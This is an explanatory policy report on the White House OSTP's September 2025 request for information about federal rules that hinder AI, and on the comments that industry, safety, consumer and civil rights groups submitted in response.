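# The White House Request for Information of September 2025 on Federal Rules That Hinder AI

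## The request of September 2025 and the plan it came from

On 26 September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president on science and technology, asked the public which federal laws, rules and procedures "unnecessarily hinder" the development, deployment and adoption of artificial intelligence. It did so through a request for information (RFI), a published call for comments that changes no rules and does not bind the agency. The *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) begins on page 46422 of volume 90 of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices. Companies, universities, state and local governments and private citizens could reply through docket OSTP-TECH-2025-0067, the public file on Regulations.gov that holds the notice and the comments on it. By the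 Federal Register's count, 793 comments arrived.

The Trump administration had spent eight months promising to clear away regulation that slows AI. With this request it asked which regulation that was.

### From executive order to Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for keeping the United States dominant in the field. White House advisers were also to identify any agency actions taken under Biden's order that obstructed the new policy, and agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind them, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Where that would take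 time, agencies were to offer any exemptions their existing rules allowed. The September request divides the work in the same way, with White House staff looking for obstacles and the agencies holding the legal power to remove them.

OSTP first asked the public for help in February, with the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025). Respondents could propose "concrete AI policy actions" on any relevant topic, and the suggested topics included chips, data centres, energy, intellectual property, procurement and export controls. Submissions could run to 15 pages and were due by 15 March. The office of NITRD, the federal computing-research programme, ran the exercise for OSTP. After removing duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request, NITRD posted 10,068 responses as *Comments Received in Response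 to: Request for Information*.

In *The People Have Spoken*, Harvard researchers Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of those responses closely and used a language model to label the whole set. They found that technology companies asked for innovation, global competitiveness and preemption (the overriding of state law by federal law), while "civil society" asked for accountability, safety and democratic safeguards. But their "civil society" category includes private individuals, trade associations and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase, so they measured the gap between technology firms and nearly everyone else.

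The White House published the plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on 23 July under the names of Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser. Its first policy heading is "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", and the first recommendation under it is the September request. OSTP was to ask businesses and the public about "current Federal regulations that hinder AI innovation and adoption", and then to "work with relevant Federal agencies to take appropriate action".

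The second recommendation went to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and reviews their major regulations. OMB was to help every federal agency find, and then revise or repeal, whatever "unnecessarily" hinders AI development or deployment, from formal regulations down to guidance, memoranda and agreements with other agencies. This went further than OSTP's task of gathering evidence and coordinating. The White House tied OMB's work to Executive Order 14192 of 31 January 2025, which requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. OMB did not have to wait for the comments OSTP requested before starting, so it is hard to credit any later repeal to the request alone.

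Under the remaining three recommendations, agencies would consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI funding. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI laws interfere with its work. The administration would review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and past orders for theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation".

Neither the Plan nor the request for information had the force of law. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), described the Plan's contents as nonbinding policy goals. *AI in every home*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, contrasted the Plan with three executive orders released alongside it, which bind federal agencies and cover "woke" AI in government, data centre permits and AI exports. No such order backed the request for information.

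### What OSTP can do

Congress created OSTP in 1976, after President Nixon abolished the previous White House science staff. Its job is to advise the president and coordinate science and technology policy across the government (Blevins, 2023, *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, Congressional Research Service). The office is small, and Congress gave it $7.96 million for the 2023 fiscal year.

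Section 6614 of title 42 of the U.S. Code requires the director of OSTP to give the president "periodic reviews" of federal statutes and regulations that may interfere with "desirable technological innovation", with recommendations for their "elimination, reform, or updating". The September request closely fits this duty Congress gave the office, even if its subject is unusual. But such a review can only advise the president. The same part of the Code gives OSTP no power to write, waive or repeal another agency's rule.

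The office's influence comes from its director's access to the president and the departments. Kratsios is also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, a post the director did not hold in Trump's first term. Blevins notes that this post can bring extra status and closeness to the president, and that its holder runs the National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet-level body that coordinates science policy across departments. An agency head therefore has good reason to take a call from Kratsios about an awkward regulation. The agency still decides what to do about the regulation and has to defend that decision if someone sues.

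### How a comment could become a legal change

OSTP stated in the notice that it "will not respond to individual submissions" and that nobody should treat a submission as a binding commitment to pursue the ideas in it. It would not pay respondents for their work. It also warned them to leave out confidential and proprietary information, since it might publish everything it received. A firm whose best evidence of a rule's cost was in its own accounts therefore had to leave that evidence out or risk its publication.

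Suppose a federal food-safety rule requires a trained employee to inspect a production line every hour, and a manufacturer wants to use a camera system instead. The manufacturer writes to OSTP, cites the rule and describes what the cameras could do. OSTP's staff read the comment and decide whether to raise it with the agency that administers the rule, and the agency does not have to agree. In *OSTP Seeks Input on Regulatory Reform to Support AI Innovation*, the engineers' society ASME expected the comments to inform such talks with agencies, which would cover modernising regulations, writing guidance and running pilot programmes.

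If the agency does agree, its next move depends on the wording of the rule and on who wrote it.

- The wording may leave some room. The agency can then issue guidance, a statement of how it reads or will enforce the law, explaining that an employee who watches the camera alerts is "looking over" the line. Guidance is quick, because an agency can usually publish it without a formal comment period. It is not itself a binding rule, and a later administration can withdraw it just as quickly.
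- The wording may leave no room, but the law may let the agency excuse particular firms. The agency can then grant a waiver: permission not to follow the rule, usually for a limited time and on conditions. The manufacturer gets its cameras and the rule stands for everyone else.
- The agency may want to change the rule for the whole industry. It then needs notice-and-comment rulemaking, the normal procedure under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes a proposal, takes comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule with its reasons, which a court can review. Repealing a rule normally takes the same steps as making one, and often more than a year. Comments in OSTP's docket cannot stand in for that process.
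- Congress may have written the hourly human check into a statute. No agency can then remove it, and the manufacturer needs a new law.

The administration accepted this last limit before the notice came out. At a hearing on 10 September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz repeated Kratsios's point in testimony that the executive branch "can only go so far" and argued that Congress must pass legislation too (Senate Commerce Committee, transcript of *AI've Got a Plan*, 2026).

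A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which firms test products while the regulator waives or relaxes some rules. The White House recommended sandboxes in the Plan and named the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission as agencies that could enable them, on the condition that participants share their data and results openly. At the same hearing, Cruz announced the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would allow two-year waivers across the federal government. One reason to want a statute is that existing law gives some agencies wide discretion to excuse firms from rules and others hardly any.

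The notice covers only federal rules, although most AI lawmaking was happening in the states, as the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *White House Seeks Industry Input on Laws and Rules that Hinder AI Development* (2025). A White House plan or request for comments cannot set aside a state's AI law. That takes preemption, which requires an act of Congress or a regulation that an agency issues under powers Congress has given it. In the Plan, the White House said that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws", though it wanted to steer federal money away from states with burdensome ones. Some respondents raised state law anyway. The International Center for Law & Economics, for example, asked Congress to preempt conflicting state laws on how developers design and train AI models.

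### What the notice says about existing rules

Sources give different dates for the notice because it passed through several stages. An official at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) signed it on 24 September 2025, the date the law firm Wiley uses in *Advancing AI Action Plan, OSTP Seeks Comment on Regulatory Barriers* (2025). The Federal Register put it on public inspection at 8:45 am on 25 September and published it on Friday 26 September. OSTP's pre-publication text set the deadline at 30 days after publication. That fell on a Sunday, and the printed notice gave a deadline of 11:59 pm Eastern time on Monday 27 October.

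The tone is milder than the Plan's talk of red tape. OSTP wrote that the country cannot realise AI's benefits through "complete de-regulation", and that good policy frameworks enable innovation "while safeguarding the public interest". It gave a practical reason: safeguards build public trust, and people adopt what they trust. Its complaint was about age. Most federal rules predate modern AI, OSTP argued, and rest on assumptions about systems that humans operate. It listed five:

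- a human being makes each decision, and can document and explain the reasons for it;
- legal responsibility falls on a person, or on an identifiable point of decision in an organisation;
- a human oversees the operation, reviews it or can step in;
- data rules need not allow for the scale at which AI systems take in data, or for the way they reuse it and train on it;
- the thing under test is a fixed product or a human service, and does not go on learning after approval.

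OSTP gave examples of these from two sectors. Rules for medical devices, telehealth and patient privacy assume a human clinician and a device that changes in separate, identifiable updates, which makes them awkward to apply to a diagnostic tool that updates continuously. Transport safety standards assume a driver or operator, which raises questions about the conditions in which an autonomous vehicle may run and how to investigate a crash when nobody was driving. In both cases OSTP wrote only that the old framework "may" cause difficulty. It cited no particular regulation and gave no estimate of cost or delay, and it wanted commenters to supply that evidence.

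It then sorted the barriers into five categories.

| Category | What OSTP meant | OSTP's example | Remedy OSTP named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory mismatch | A rule assumes human operators, but an agency could often still meet its goal by applying it flexibly | Mandatory human supervision or documentation | Waivers, exemptions, pilot programmes, conditional approvals, time-limited experimental authorities |
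| Structural incompatibility | The legal framework has no way to accommodate the AI use | Statutes that call for a human decision-maker; bans on automated data practices | Legislation or a comprehensive revision of the regulations |
| Lack of regulatory clarity | Existing law plausibly covers the AI use, but firms cannot be sure how to comply | None | Guidance, interpretive rules, sector standards, clearer enforcement priorities |
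| Direct hindrance | A rule targets AI itself | Guidance that keeps federal workers from using AI on their work computers | None |
| Organisational factors | Gaps in skills, capacity or acceptance affect how people use the rules | Agencies unaware of flexibility they already have | None |

The first three categories effectively sort problems by who has to act. A requirement for human supervision, for example, counts as a mismatch if an agency can waive it, and as a structural incompatibility if only Congress or a full rewrite of the regulations can remove it. A commenter who chose the wrong category was probably asking the wrong body for help.

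OSTP asserted that "a number of regulations" target AI directly and are a major hindrance, yet its only example restricts the government's own staff. It named no federal rule aimed at private AI developers. Biden's order, the obvious candidate, had already been revoked. The notice therefore mainly concerns older rules about medicine, transport and the like, whose writers did not have AI in mind. Many of those rules protect people from harms that have little to do with who or what is operating the equipment.

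### The six questions

Question (i) asks which AI activities federal rules are holding back, and what AI capability would become possible without the barrier. Question (ii) asks for the exact statutes, regulations or policies that create barriers in the respondent's sector, with citations to the U.S. Code or the Code of Federal Regulations. The citations matter because an agency can do very little with a general complaint that doesn't identify a specific provision.

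The other four questions are about remedies and closely follow the categories. In question (iii), OSTP asks which administrative tools, such as waivers, exemptions and experimental authorities, are "available, but underutilized". In question (iv), on structural incompatibility, it asks what changes to the law would allow deployment "while preserving regulatory objectives". Question (v) is about what kind of clarification would help most where the law is unclear, and question (vi) is about what the government should do about organisational obstacles. No question is specifically about direct hindrance, though question (i) is broad enough to cover it.

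OSTP asks respondents to keep a rule's purpose intact only in question (iv). It says elsewhere in the notice that waivers can preserve regulatory objectives, but it left that condition out of question (iii). A company could answer the first three questions in full without mentioning what the rule protects or who would bear the risk if an agency stopped applying it. A good answer to question (v), by contrast, might be more federal guidance and technical standards.

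OSTP did not ask where AI needs new rules. *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI* (Khosla, Fisher and Randolph, 2025) called the request "precisely the wrong question" at a time of growing concern about unregulated AI. But OSTP invited "all interested parties" to reply, so people who thought the existing rules were too weak could say so in the same docket.

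## What businesses and free-market groups asked OSTP to change

The docket held 243 comments shortly before the deadline, and the Federal Register page showed 793 by June 2026. Many of the larger organisations dated their letters on the last day. The response was much smaller than the one to February's request on the Action Plan.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic analysis of the 793 comments. Carvão and colleagues studied the earlier set. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments from 40 federal AI dockets, all of which had led to some government response, and found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. For OSTP's request, the best available evidence is the letters that organisations put on their own websites. These come mostly from established groups with policy staff,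 so they are not a representative sample.

Four business associations answered at length. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent the longest list, with 41 numbered items, in a letter by Richards (2025), who directs its technology policy. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, went through the rules sector by sector. Business Roundtable, which represents the chief executives of more than 200 large companies, gave a shorter list in its *Response to Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*. The Consumer Technology Association, which has over 1,200 member companies, covered topics ranging from truck warning lights to trade agreements.

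The four letters overlap too much to count as independent evidence. The Chamber's and TechNet's sentences on federal cloud approvals match almost word for word. The Chamber and the Consumer Technology Association object to the same three Biden-era documents for the same two reasons. A company can belong to several associations, so a complaint that appears in three letters may have started with one firm.

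### The federal rules they named

The banking requests were largely about guidance, such as SR 11-7, which sets out how the Federal Reserve expects banks to test and document the models they rely on. Richards called it "de facto regulation", issued under 12 U.S.C. §§ 1818 and 1831p-1. He complained that it demands extensive documentation even for low-risk tools and wanted exemptions for them. Business Roundtable went further and asked the Federal Reserve to declare that SR 11-7 does not apply to generative AI, or to "agentic" AI that carries out tasks by itself. That would exempt systems because of how they work, regardless of what banks use them for, which is hard to reconcile with the Roundtable's principle in the same letter that regulation should depend on the use of AI and not the type of model.

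Banks must also send the government a suspicious activity report when they suspect money laundering or fraud. Richards wrote that current rules (31 U.S.C. § 5318(g) and 12 CFR § 21.11) require humans to review and file these reports. In the next sentence, he wrote that no rule clearly permits or prohibits fully automated filing. These statements contradict each other, and guidance alone would be enough to allow automated filing only if the second is correct.

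The groups made their clearest case against vehicle rules. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, pointed out that one federal safety standard requires foot-operated brakes (49 CFR § 571.135). The Chamber, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association all asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to drop requirements for manual controls in self-driving cars. A manufacturer can already petition for an exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30113 if its vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. But when General Motors filed such a petition in January 2018, the agency took 15 months to put it out for public comment and still had not decided when the company gave up in 2020.

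Driverless trucks have a similar problem. When a truck stops on the roadside, someone must put out warning triangles within ten minutes, and a driverless truck has nobody aboard to do it. Aurora and Waymo, which develop self-driving vehicles, petitioned in 2023 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Department of Transportation granted a temporary waiver in October 2025, while OSTP's docket was still open. TechNet also cited the limits on drivers' working hours (49 CFR Part 395), which are meant to prevent fatigue.

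The medical requests are harder to assess. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves high-risk devices as fixed designs under 21 CFR Part 814, so each update to a device's software could need a new review. To address this, the FDA uses predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer sets out in advance what it will change and how it will test the result. Richards wanted the FDA to use these plans more widely, and Business Roundtable wanted them allowed in more types of application. TechNet wrote of "the absence of an approved pathway for adaptive learning models", which seems too strong because the FDA finalised its guidance on the plans in December 2024. The Consumer Technology Association counted more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had approved, the first in 1995.

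For medical AI, payment may matter as much as approval. AdvaMed (2025), the device makers' association, put Medicare first among its recommendations. One reason, according to the Consumer Technology Association, is that Medicare pays for some services by the time they take, so a clinic that buys software to work faster may earn less.

TechNet gave the most specific example on health privacy. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without moving any patient's records. TechNet argued that the privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA, 45 CFR Part 160) often presume that a particular clinician opened a particular record at a particular time, and that hospitals don't know how to log an algorithm's access. It asked for guidance or a new rule. On financial data, Richards cited the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act (15 U.S.C. §§ 6801–6809), under which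 sending customer records to a cloud provider to train a model can count as "sharing" them, which gives customers a right to opt out. He asked regulators to clarify how banks may use anonymised data and to make explicit exceptions for preventing fraud.

Firms that sell AI to the government have to go through its security reviews. According to Richards and TechNet, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, often requires a full new review when a company adds an AI feature to an approved product. Richards said Defense Department approval takes 8 to 12 months. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised FedRAMP 20x, a newer version that replaces one-off audits with automated checks, and asked the Defense Department to move towards it. Because the government is the customer, it can change these requirements without removing a protection from the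 public, except where a system holds the public's data.

Lehane devoted much of OpenAI's 11-page letter to electricity. He proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, about twice the 51 gigawatts that the United States added in 2024, when China added 429. To meet it, he wanted faster permits under the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act and shorter environmental reviews. Business Roundtable put the median time for a full environmental impact statement at about 26 months, down from nearly four years in 2018. Richards supported a single nationwide permit for data centres under section 404 of the Clean Water Act. These laws also slow down warehouses and pipelines, so the argument for changing them is old, and AI mostly makes it more urgent. A good part of what OpenAI wanted was federal money, including wider tax credits, loans and a national reserve of copper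 and other materials.

### A refused loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give specific reasons, and Regulation B (12 CFR Part 1002) implements that requirement. As Fruits and colleagues note, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position in a 2022 circular that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving those reasons.

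This is easy with an old-fashioned scorecard. The lender gives the applicant points for each item in her file and adds them up, and the items that lost her the most points are the reasons.

Many machine-learning models do not add up like that, because the effect of one item depends on the others. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 600, and the model gives 580 to an applicant with high card balances and a new job. She would have scored 620 with only one of these problems, or with neither. Changing either would have gained her 40 points and the loan. But blaming each for 40 points would overstate the total, because the two together lowered her score by only 40. The lender could assign 20 points to each, as one popular method would, but that split is a convention. A real model may have hundreds of inputs, and two reasonable conventions can lead the lender to list different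 reasons first in her letter.

Fruits and colleagues describe three choices for the lender, each with a drawback: give up the complex model even if it better predicts who will repay, construct an explanation after the decision, or invest in tools that can explain any model.

Richards proposed an "explainability safe harbor", which would let lenders use such models "under internal governance systems" while still meeting the Act's transparency requirements. A safe harbour normally means that anyone who meets certain conditions counts as complying with the law. Richards did not say what the conditions would be or what the lender's letter to an applicant would have to contain, but the conditions would presumably concern how the lender tests and documents its model. A regulator would then check whether the lender had managed the model properly, and might no longer ask whether the letter was accurate.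 The statute requires lenders to give reasons, so an agency could perhaps define how specific a reason must be, but only Congress could remove the requirement.

A letter that gives the true reason is much more useful to the applicant than a vague or inaccurate one. If the reason is her card balances, she can pay them down and apply again. If it is a debt belonging to someone else with her name, she can get the record corrected. If it looks like a stand-in for her race or age, she may have the start of a discrimination claim. The Chamber also wanted such claims to require proof of intent, which would make that evidence even more valuable.

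A better model, however, might have approved the applicant in the first place, and would presumably give loans to some people whom a crude scorecard refuses. Neither Richards nor Fruits and colleagues estimated how many. Fruits and colleagues also argued that none of the lender's three choices directly serves the policy's goal, which they take to be similar approval rates for similarly qualified people in different groups. That argument leaves out what the applicant can do if she knows why she was refused. TechNet's request for joint guidance on which kinds of explanation are acceptable, along with supervised testing, was more modest and is easier to defend. Lenders would know which conventions they could use, and the applicant would still get her reasons.

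### Why one trade group found no rules to name

CCIA, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, told OSTP in *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* that it had "not identified specific regulations that are already in effect" with a negative impact on AI development. It had also found no federal privacy law that affects AI. The Chamber, by contrast, listed 41 items.

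CCIA and the Chamber gave different answers mostly because they were talking about different activities. CCIA wrote about developing AI, while the Chamber also speaks for companies that use it. OSTP had asked about both. A company that trains a language model needs chips, electricity, data and engineers, but not a federal licence. When a bank uses the same model to score borrowers, or a hospital uses it to read scans, federal rules apply, and they mainly bind the bank and the hospital.

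The Chamber's list is also padded with several objections that don't depend on AI, such as those to the rules requiring drug companies to distribute printed medication guides (21 CFR § 208.24) and deliver certain generic-drug notices on paper.

Still, CCIA's statement is a little too strong even for developers. Lehane named two sets of existing laws that hinder safety testing of models. Under export controls, a company may need a licence before a foreign employee can study whether a model helps with chemical or biological weapons, and Lehane asked for general authorisation for this work. A company that checks whether its model will produce sexual images of children also risks breaking the laws against making them. Lehane asked for immunity under strict controls for this testing, and Richards also wanted an exemption for it. These narrow requests would make it easier to find dangerous behaviour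 before release.

Rules aimed at AI itself, OSTP's "direct hindrance" category, were also scarce in the letters. The three documents that the Chamber and the Consumer Technology Association both named were the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden, a government report on open models, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. None of them is a binding regulation. The Consumer Technology Association wanted the framework revised because state bills increasingly cite it as a baseline. It also proposed that any company following the framework should count as compliant on AI governance.

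The best example of a binding federal rule on AI in the submissions was a requirement in 45 CFR Part 170 that makers of certified health record systems disclose information about the predictive tools they supply. TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association both found it too rigid. TechNet also objected to a Commerce Department rule on exporting "frontier" models, apparently the AI Diffusion Rule, which the department had withdrawn in May 2025. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a free-market campaign group, noted the withdrawal in a letter that named no existing federal rule to repeal.

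CCIA was worried about what might come next: import controls on data-centre equipment, bills in Congress about chips, and state laws. It suggested that the government regularly review whether each regulation is working. It was the only business association to concede that a minor burden on AI would not justify scrapping a rule that does a lot of good.

### State laws, which OSTP had not asked about

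Each of the eight groups in the table nonetheless asked for limits on state AI laws.

| Respondent | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Richards, US Chamber of Commerce | Federal preemption, with insurance left to the states |
| Business Roundtable | Broad preemption, the first policy request in its letter |
| CCIA | At least partial preemption, with no room for states to add requirements in the areas it covers |
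| Consumer Technology Association | Preemption of conflicting laws, and a formal call from OSTP for a moratorium |
| TechNet | A moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until federal standards exist |
| Americans for Prosperity | A temporary moratorium on new AI regulations until a national framework exists |
| Fruits and colleagues, International Center for Law & Economics | Preemption only of laws on how developers design, train and validate models |
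| Lehane, OpenAI | Preemption of state frontier-safety laws for companies that work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

Alliance for the Future, another advocacy group, likewise put a single national framework first among its six priorities.

Commenters usually cited the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators had introduced in 2025. CCIA tracked more than 1,100 and found that nearly 200 passed, which is the more useful number because most bills fail. Richards quoted a Common Sense Institute forecast that Colorado's AI law, which was not due to take effect until June 2026, could leave the state with up to 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less output.

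Fruits and colleagues made the most careful argument. They said a pork producer can keep a separate supply for California, but a developer cannot sensibly train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state's rules on training would apply everywhere. That is a fair point about laws that dictate how to build a model. It is weaker against their main example, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish documentation about their training data. A developer can comply by publishing it once. The argument also barely applies to state and local rules on the use of AI, such as New York City's audit requirement for hiring software, which an employer can follow in one place and not another. Fruits and colleagues would leave states free to enforce general laws against fraud and discrimination. Other groups made broader requests and were less clear about which state laws would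 remain in force.

### Copyright

Businesses disagreed most sharply about whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted work without paying. According to Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape*, R Street, a centre-right think tank, wanted the administration to recognise training as fair use, the exception in 17 U.S.C. § 107 that permits some copying without permission. CCIA agreed and said that AI development depends on keeping fair use law. It calculated that paying even a tenth of a cent per work would cost a developer tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

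That sum would hurt a start-up but would hardly cripple OpenAI, whose planned data centres involve over $400 billion of investment in three years, by Lehane's figures. Real licence fees could, however, be far higher than a tenth of a cent. CCIA's better argument is the practical one that copyright covers every email and video from the moment somebody makes it, and a developer often has no way to find the owner.

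Publishers took the opposite view. In its *Response to the Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), the News/Media Alliance, which represents over 2,200 publishers, denied that copyright is a barrier to AI. It cited more than 150 licensing deals between rightsholders and AI developers as proof that a market can work, and asked the administration to encourage more of them. It also wanted new federal rules requiring developers to disclose what they train on and bots that collect web pages to identify themselves. CreativeFuture (2025), which speaks for the creative industries, warned against weakening property rights under the pretext of beating China.

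Both camps argued that existing copyright law supported their position, so neither had a rule for OSTP to remove. They disagreed about what the law means, and the courts were still deciding that question.

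## Objections from safety, consumer and civil rights groups

Privacy, consumer and civil rights groups defended existing law in OSTP's docket, as publishers did. Some wanted OSTP to cancel the request, while others used it to ask for stronger rules.

### What the critics wanted

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and litigation group in Washington, rejected the idea that existing laws hinder AI and asked OSTP to "withdraw this dangerous inquiry". In a Tech Policy Press article on 1 December 2025, five weeks after comments closed, Khosla and colleagues from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) also called for withdrawal. They wanted a new request about how to update the law for the problems AI causes, with public meetings and evidence from scientists.

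The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Comment on OSTP’s Request for Information* (2025), asked OSTP to keep existing consumer, labour, environmental and civil rights laws at full strength and add federal standards. These standards would require companies to test high-impact systems before release, submit to independent audits and label AI-generated content. States could set stricter rules, whereas businesses wanted federal preemption of state rules. Public Citizen did not ask OSTP to withdraw the request.

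The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) led a coalition of 34 groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union. NFHA's *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) commended OSTP for seeking input and supported modernising old rules, but opposed any change that would weaken civil rights protections. The coalition asked for independent bias audits of systems that affect housing, credit, jobs, public benefits or criminal justice, with published results and a duty to fix any problems the auditors find. It also pointed out that the Trump administration's own memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, already required many of these safeguards inside government.

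EPIC and CAIDP both signed that letter. EPIC therefore commended OSTP for consulting the public and asked it to stop in the same week. The two positions seem inconsistent, but they can be read as a fallback and a first choice.

Axios reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology wanted mandatory independent audits of high-risk systems. The center also signed the NFHA letter, and Axios' list of high-risk uses matches the letter's almost word for word, so Axios may have been describing that letter rather than a separate submission. According to Khosla and colleagues, the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, proposed enforceable, tiered rules. Its concerns ranged from online scams to AI that directs lethal weapons.

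### Severe risks

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Encode and the Future of Life Institute campaign on the dangers of advanced AI, but none appears to have published a comment on this request. Any they filed would be in the docket. ARI (2025) answered the earlier request on the Action Plan, arguing that the government's AI Safety Institute could keep the White House informed about changing risks. In the same round, ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) warned that superintelligent AI would be too dangerous for any country to build. September's request gave such groups less to comment on, because there were few federal rules on advanced models to defend.

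The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025) answered only question (v), about where the law needs clarifying. Its first request concerned companies that make DNA to order. A federal framework was to require researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision or replacement within 90 days, but by late October the White House had released neither, and suppliers did not know which guidance applied.

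Second, they asked for a way to test whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write standards for these tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would then accredit outside evaluators, who would certify companies that met the standards. Hopkins and colleagues expected a certificate to "effectively shield" a company from lawsuits. This expectation is optimistic, since courts generally treat following industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, not as a complete defence. The proposal might still help small developers, who cannot easily afford the biological tests that the largest companies run.

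Hopkins and colleagues also wanted Congress to preempt a narrow set of state AI laws, including those on biosecurity, a position closer to OpenAI's than to Public Citizen's.

### Did OSTP ask the wrong question?

EPIC complained that OSTP was "asking only for which laws hinder" AI, and listed harms that OSTP did not ask about, including biased decisions about housing and chatbots linked to teenagers' suicides. The complaint is mostly right, but the Hopkins letter shows that a safety group could use question (v) to ask for new requirements.

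The NFHA coalition could make a similar case. It wanted agencies to restore guidance on how civil rights law applies to AI, including advice for employers from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and advice on housing advertisements from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The administration withdrew the HUD document in September 2025, and later that month OSTP published its notice asking where the law was unclear.

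In OSTP's defence, a consultation can have a narrow subject, and the White House had asked a much broader question in February. Withdrawing the request would not have protected any rule. EPIC's charge that a federal agency "intends to abuse its power" is also hard to reconcile with OSTP's advisory role.

EPIC had a better argument about fairness between companies. If the government relaxes a rule, a firm that spent money complying has wasted some of it, and a competitor that ignored the rule gains an advantage. This is a poor reason to keep a bad rule forever, but a stronger objection to waivers for individual firms, whose competitors may still be paying to comply.

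Khosla and colleagues argued that OSTP had also abandoned its advisory mission. They wrote that Congress created the office to give the president accurate scientific advice, not to advance "predetermined deregulatory conclusions". They contrasted the request with earlier work such as the Obama administration's 2016 reports on AI, which covered jobs and inequality as well as innovation.

The subject of the request was well within OSTP's statutory duty to review regulations and was not much of a break with the past. Khosla and colleagues praised the AI regulatory guidance from Trump's first term, but that guidance also told agencies to avoid needlessly hampering AI. EPIC (2025) described OSTP's mission as "protecting the American people from technology harms", which is even further from the advisory job Congress gave it.

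Their criticism of OSTP's method is more convincing. OSTP reached its conclusion before asking commenters for evidence. A company that pays to comply with a rule knows what it costs, but people who benefit from the rule without knowing it exists are unlikely to write in. OSTP could correct for this imbalance by studying each rule's benefits before recommending a change.

Khosla and colleagues also invoked "Gold Standard Science", the administration's principles for reliable research. They argued that most commercial AI products would fail those principles because nobody can reproduce or inspect how the products work. But the principles are for scientific evidence, and a product can be safe and useful without meeting them. It would make more sense to apply them to companies' claims about what regulations cost.

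### Existing law as the only protection

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, so Public Citizen called existing consumer, civil rights and environmental statutes "the only meaningful safeguards currently in force". Its examples included the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people see and correct the data that lenders use, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The claim is about right for federal law, but state laws and ordinary lawsuits over negligence or defective products also offer some protection.

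Industry largely accepts the premise. According to Axios, NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, told OSTP that the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act already ban discrimination by AI. The International Center for Law & Economics recommended applying existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while evidence accumulates, because a premature AI law could impose costs that are hard to reverse. This is a reasonable case for waiting, but it depends on the existing laws staying strong. A business group that argues civil rights law makes new AI rules unnecessary cannot consistently ask the government to narrow that law.

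OSTP's best reply is that it was looking for outdated requirements within rules, "even if the core policy objectives remain valid". For example, letting a driverless truck use flashing beacons instead of warning triangles does not weaken civil rights. Public Citizen cited the record valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that regulation does not discourage innovation. But those companies mainly develop models, so their valuations are weak evidence about innovation at the hospitals and banks that federal rules bind.

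The NFHA coalition objected to OSTP's term "regulatory mismatch". It replied that human oversight, explanations and legal responsibility are safeguards, not outdated assumptions. Either OSTP or the coalition can be right, depending on the rule. A roadside beacon can replace a person if it warns traffic equally well. But when an agency cuts off someone's benefits, much of the rule's purpose may be to give her a person who can listen and reverse the decision. The coalition wanted oversight in proportion to the risk, and bans where human review cannot prevent severe abuses.

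### Trust and the polls

Public Citizen argued that distrust holds AI back more than regulation does, and that strong rules would make people more willing to use it. OSTP said much the same in its notice, but the two disagreed about which rules would earn the public's trust. The critics cited opinion polls in support of their position.

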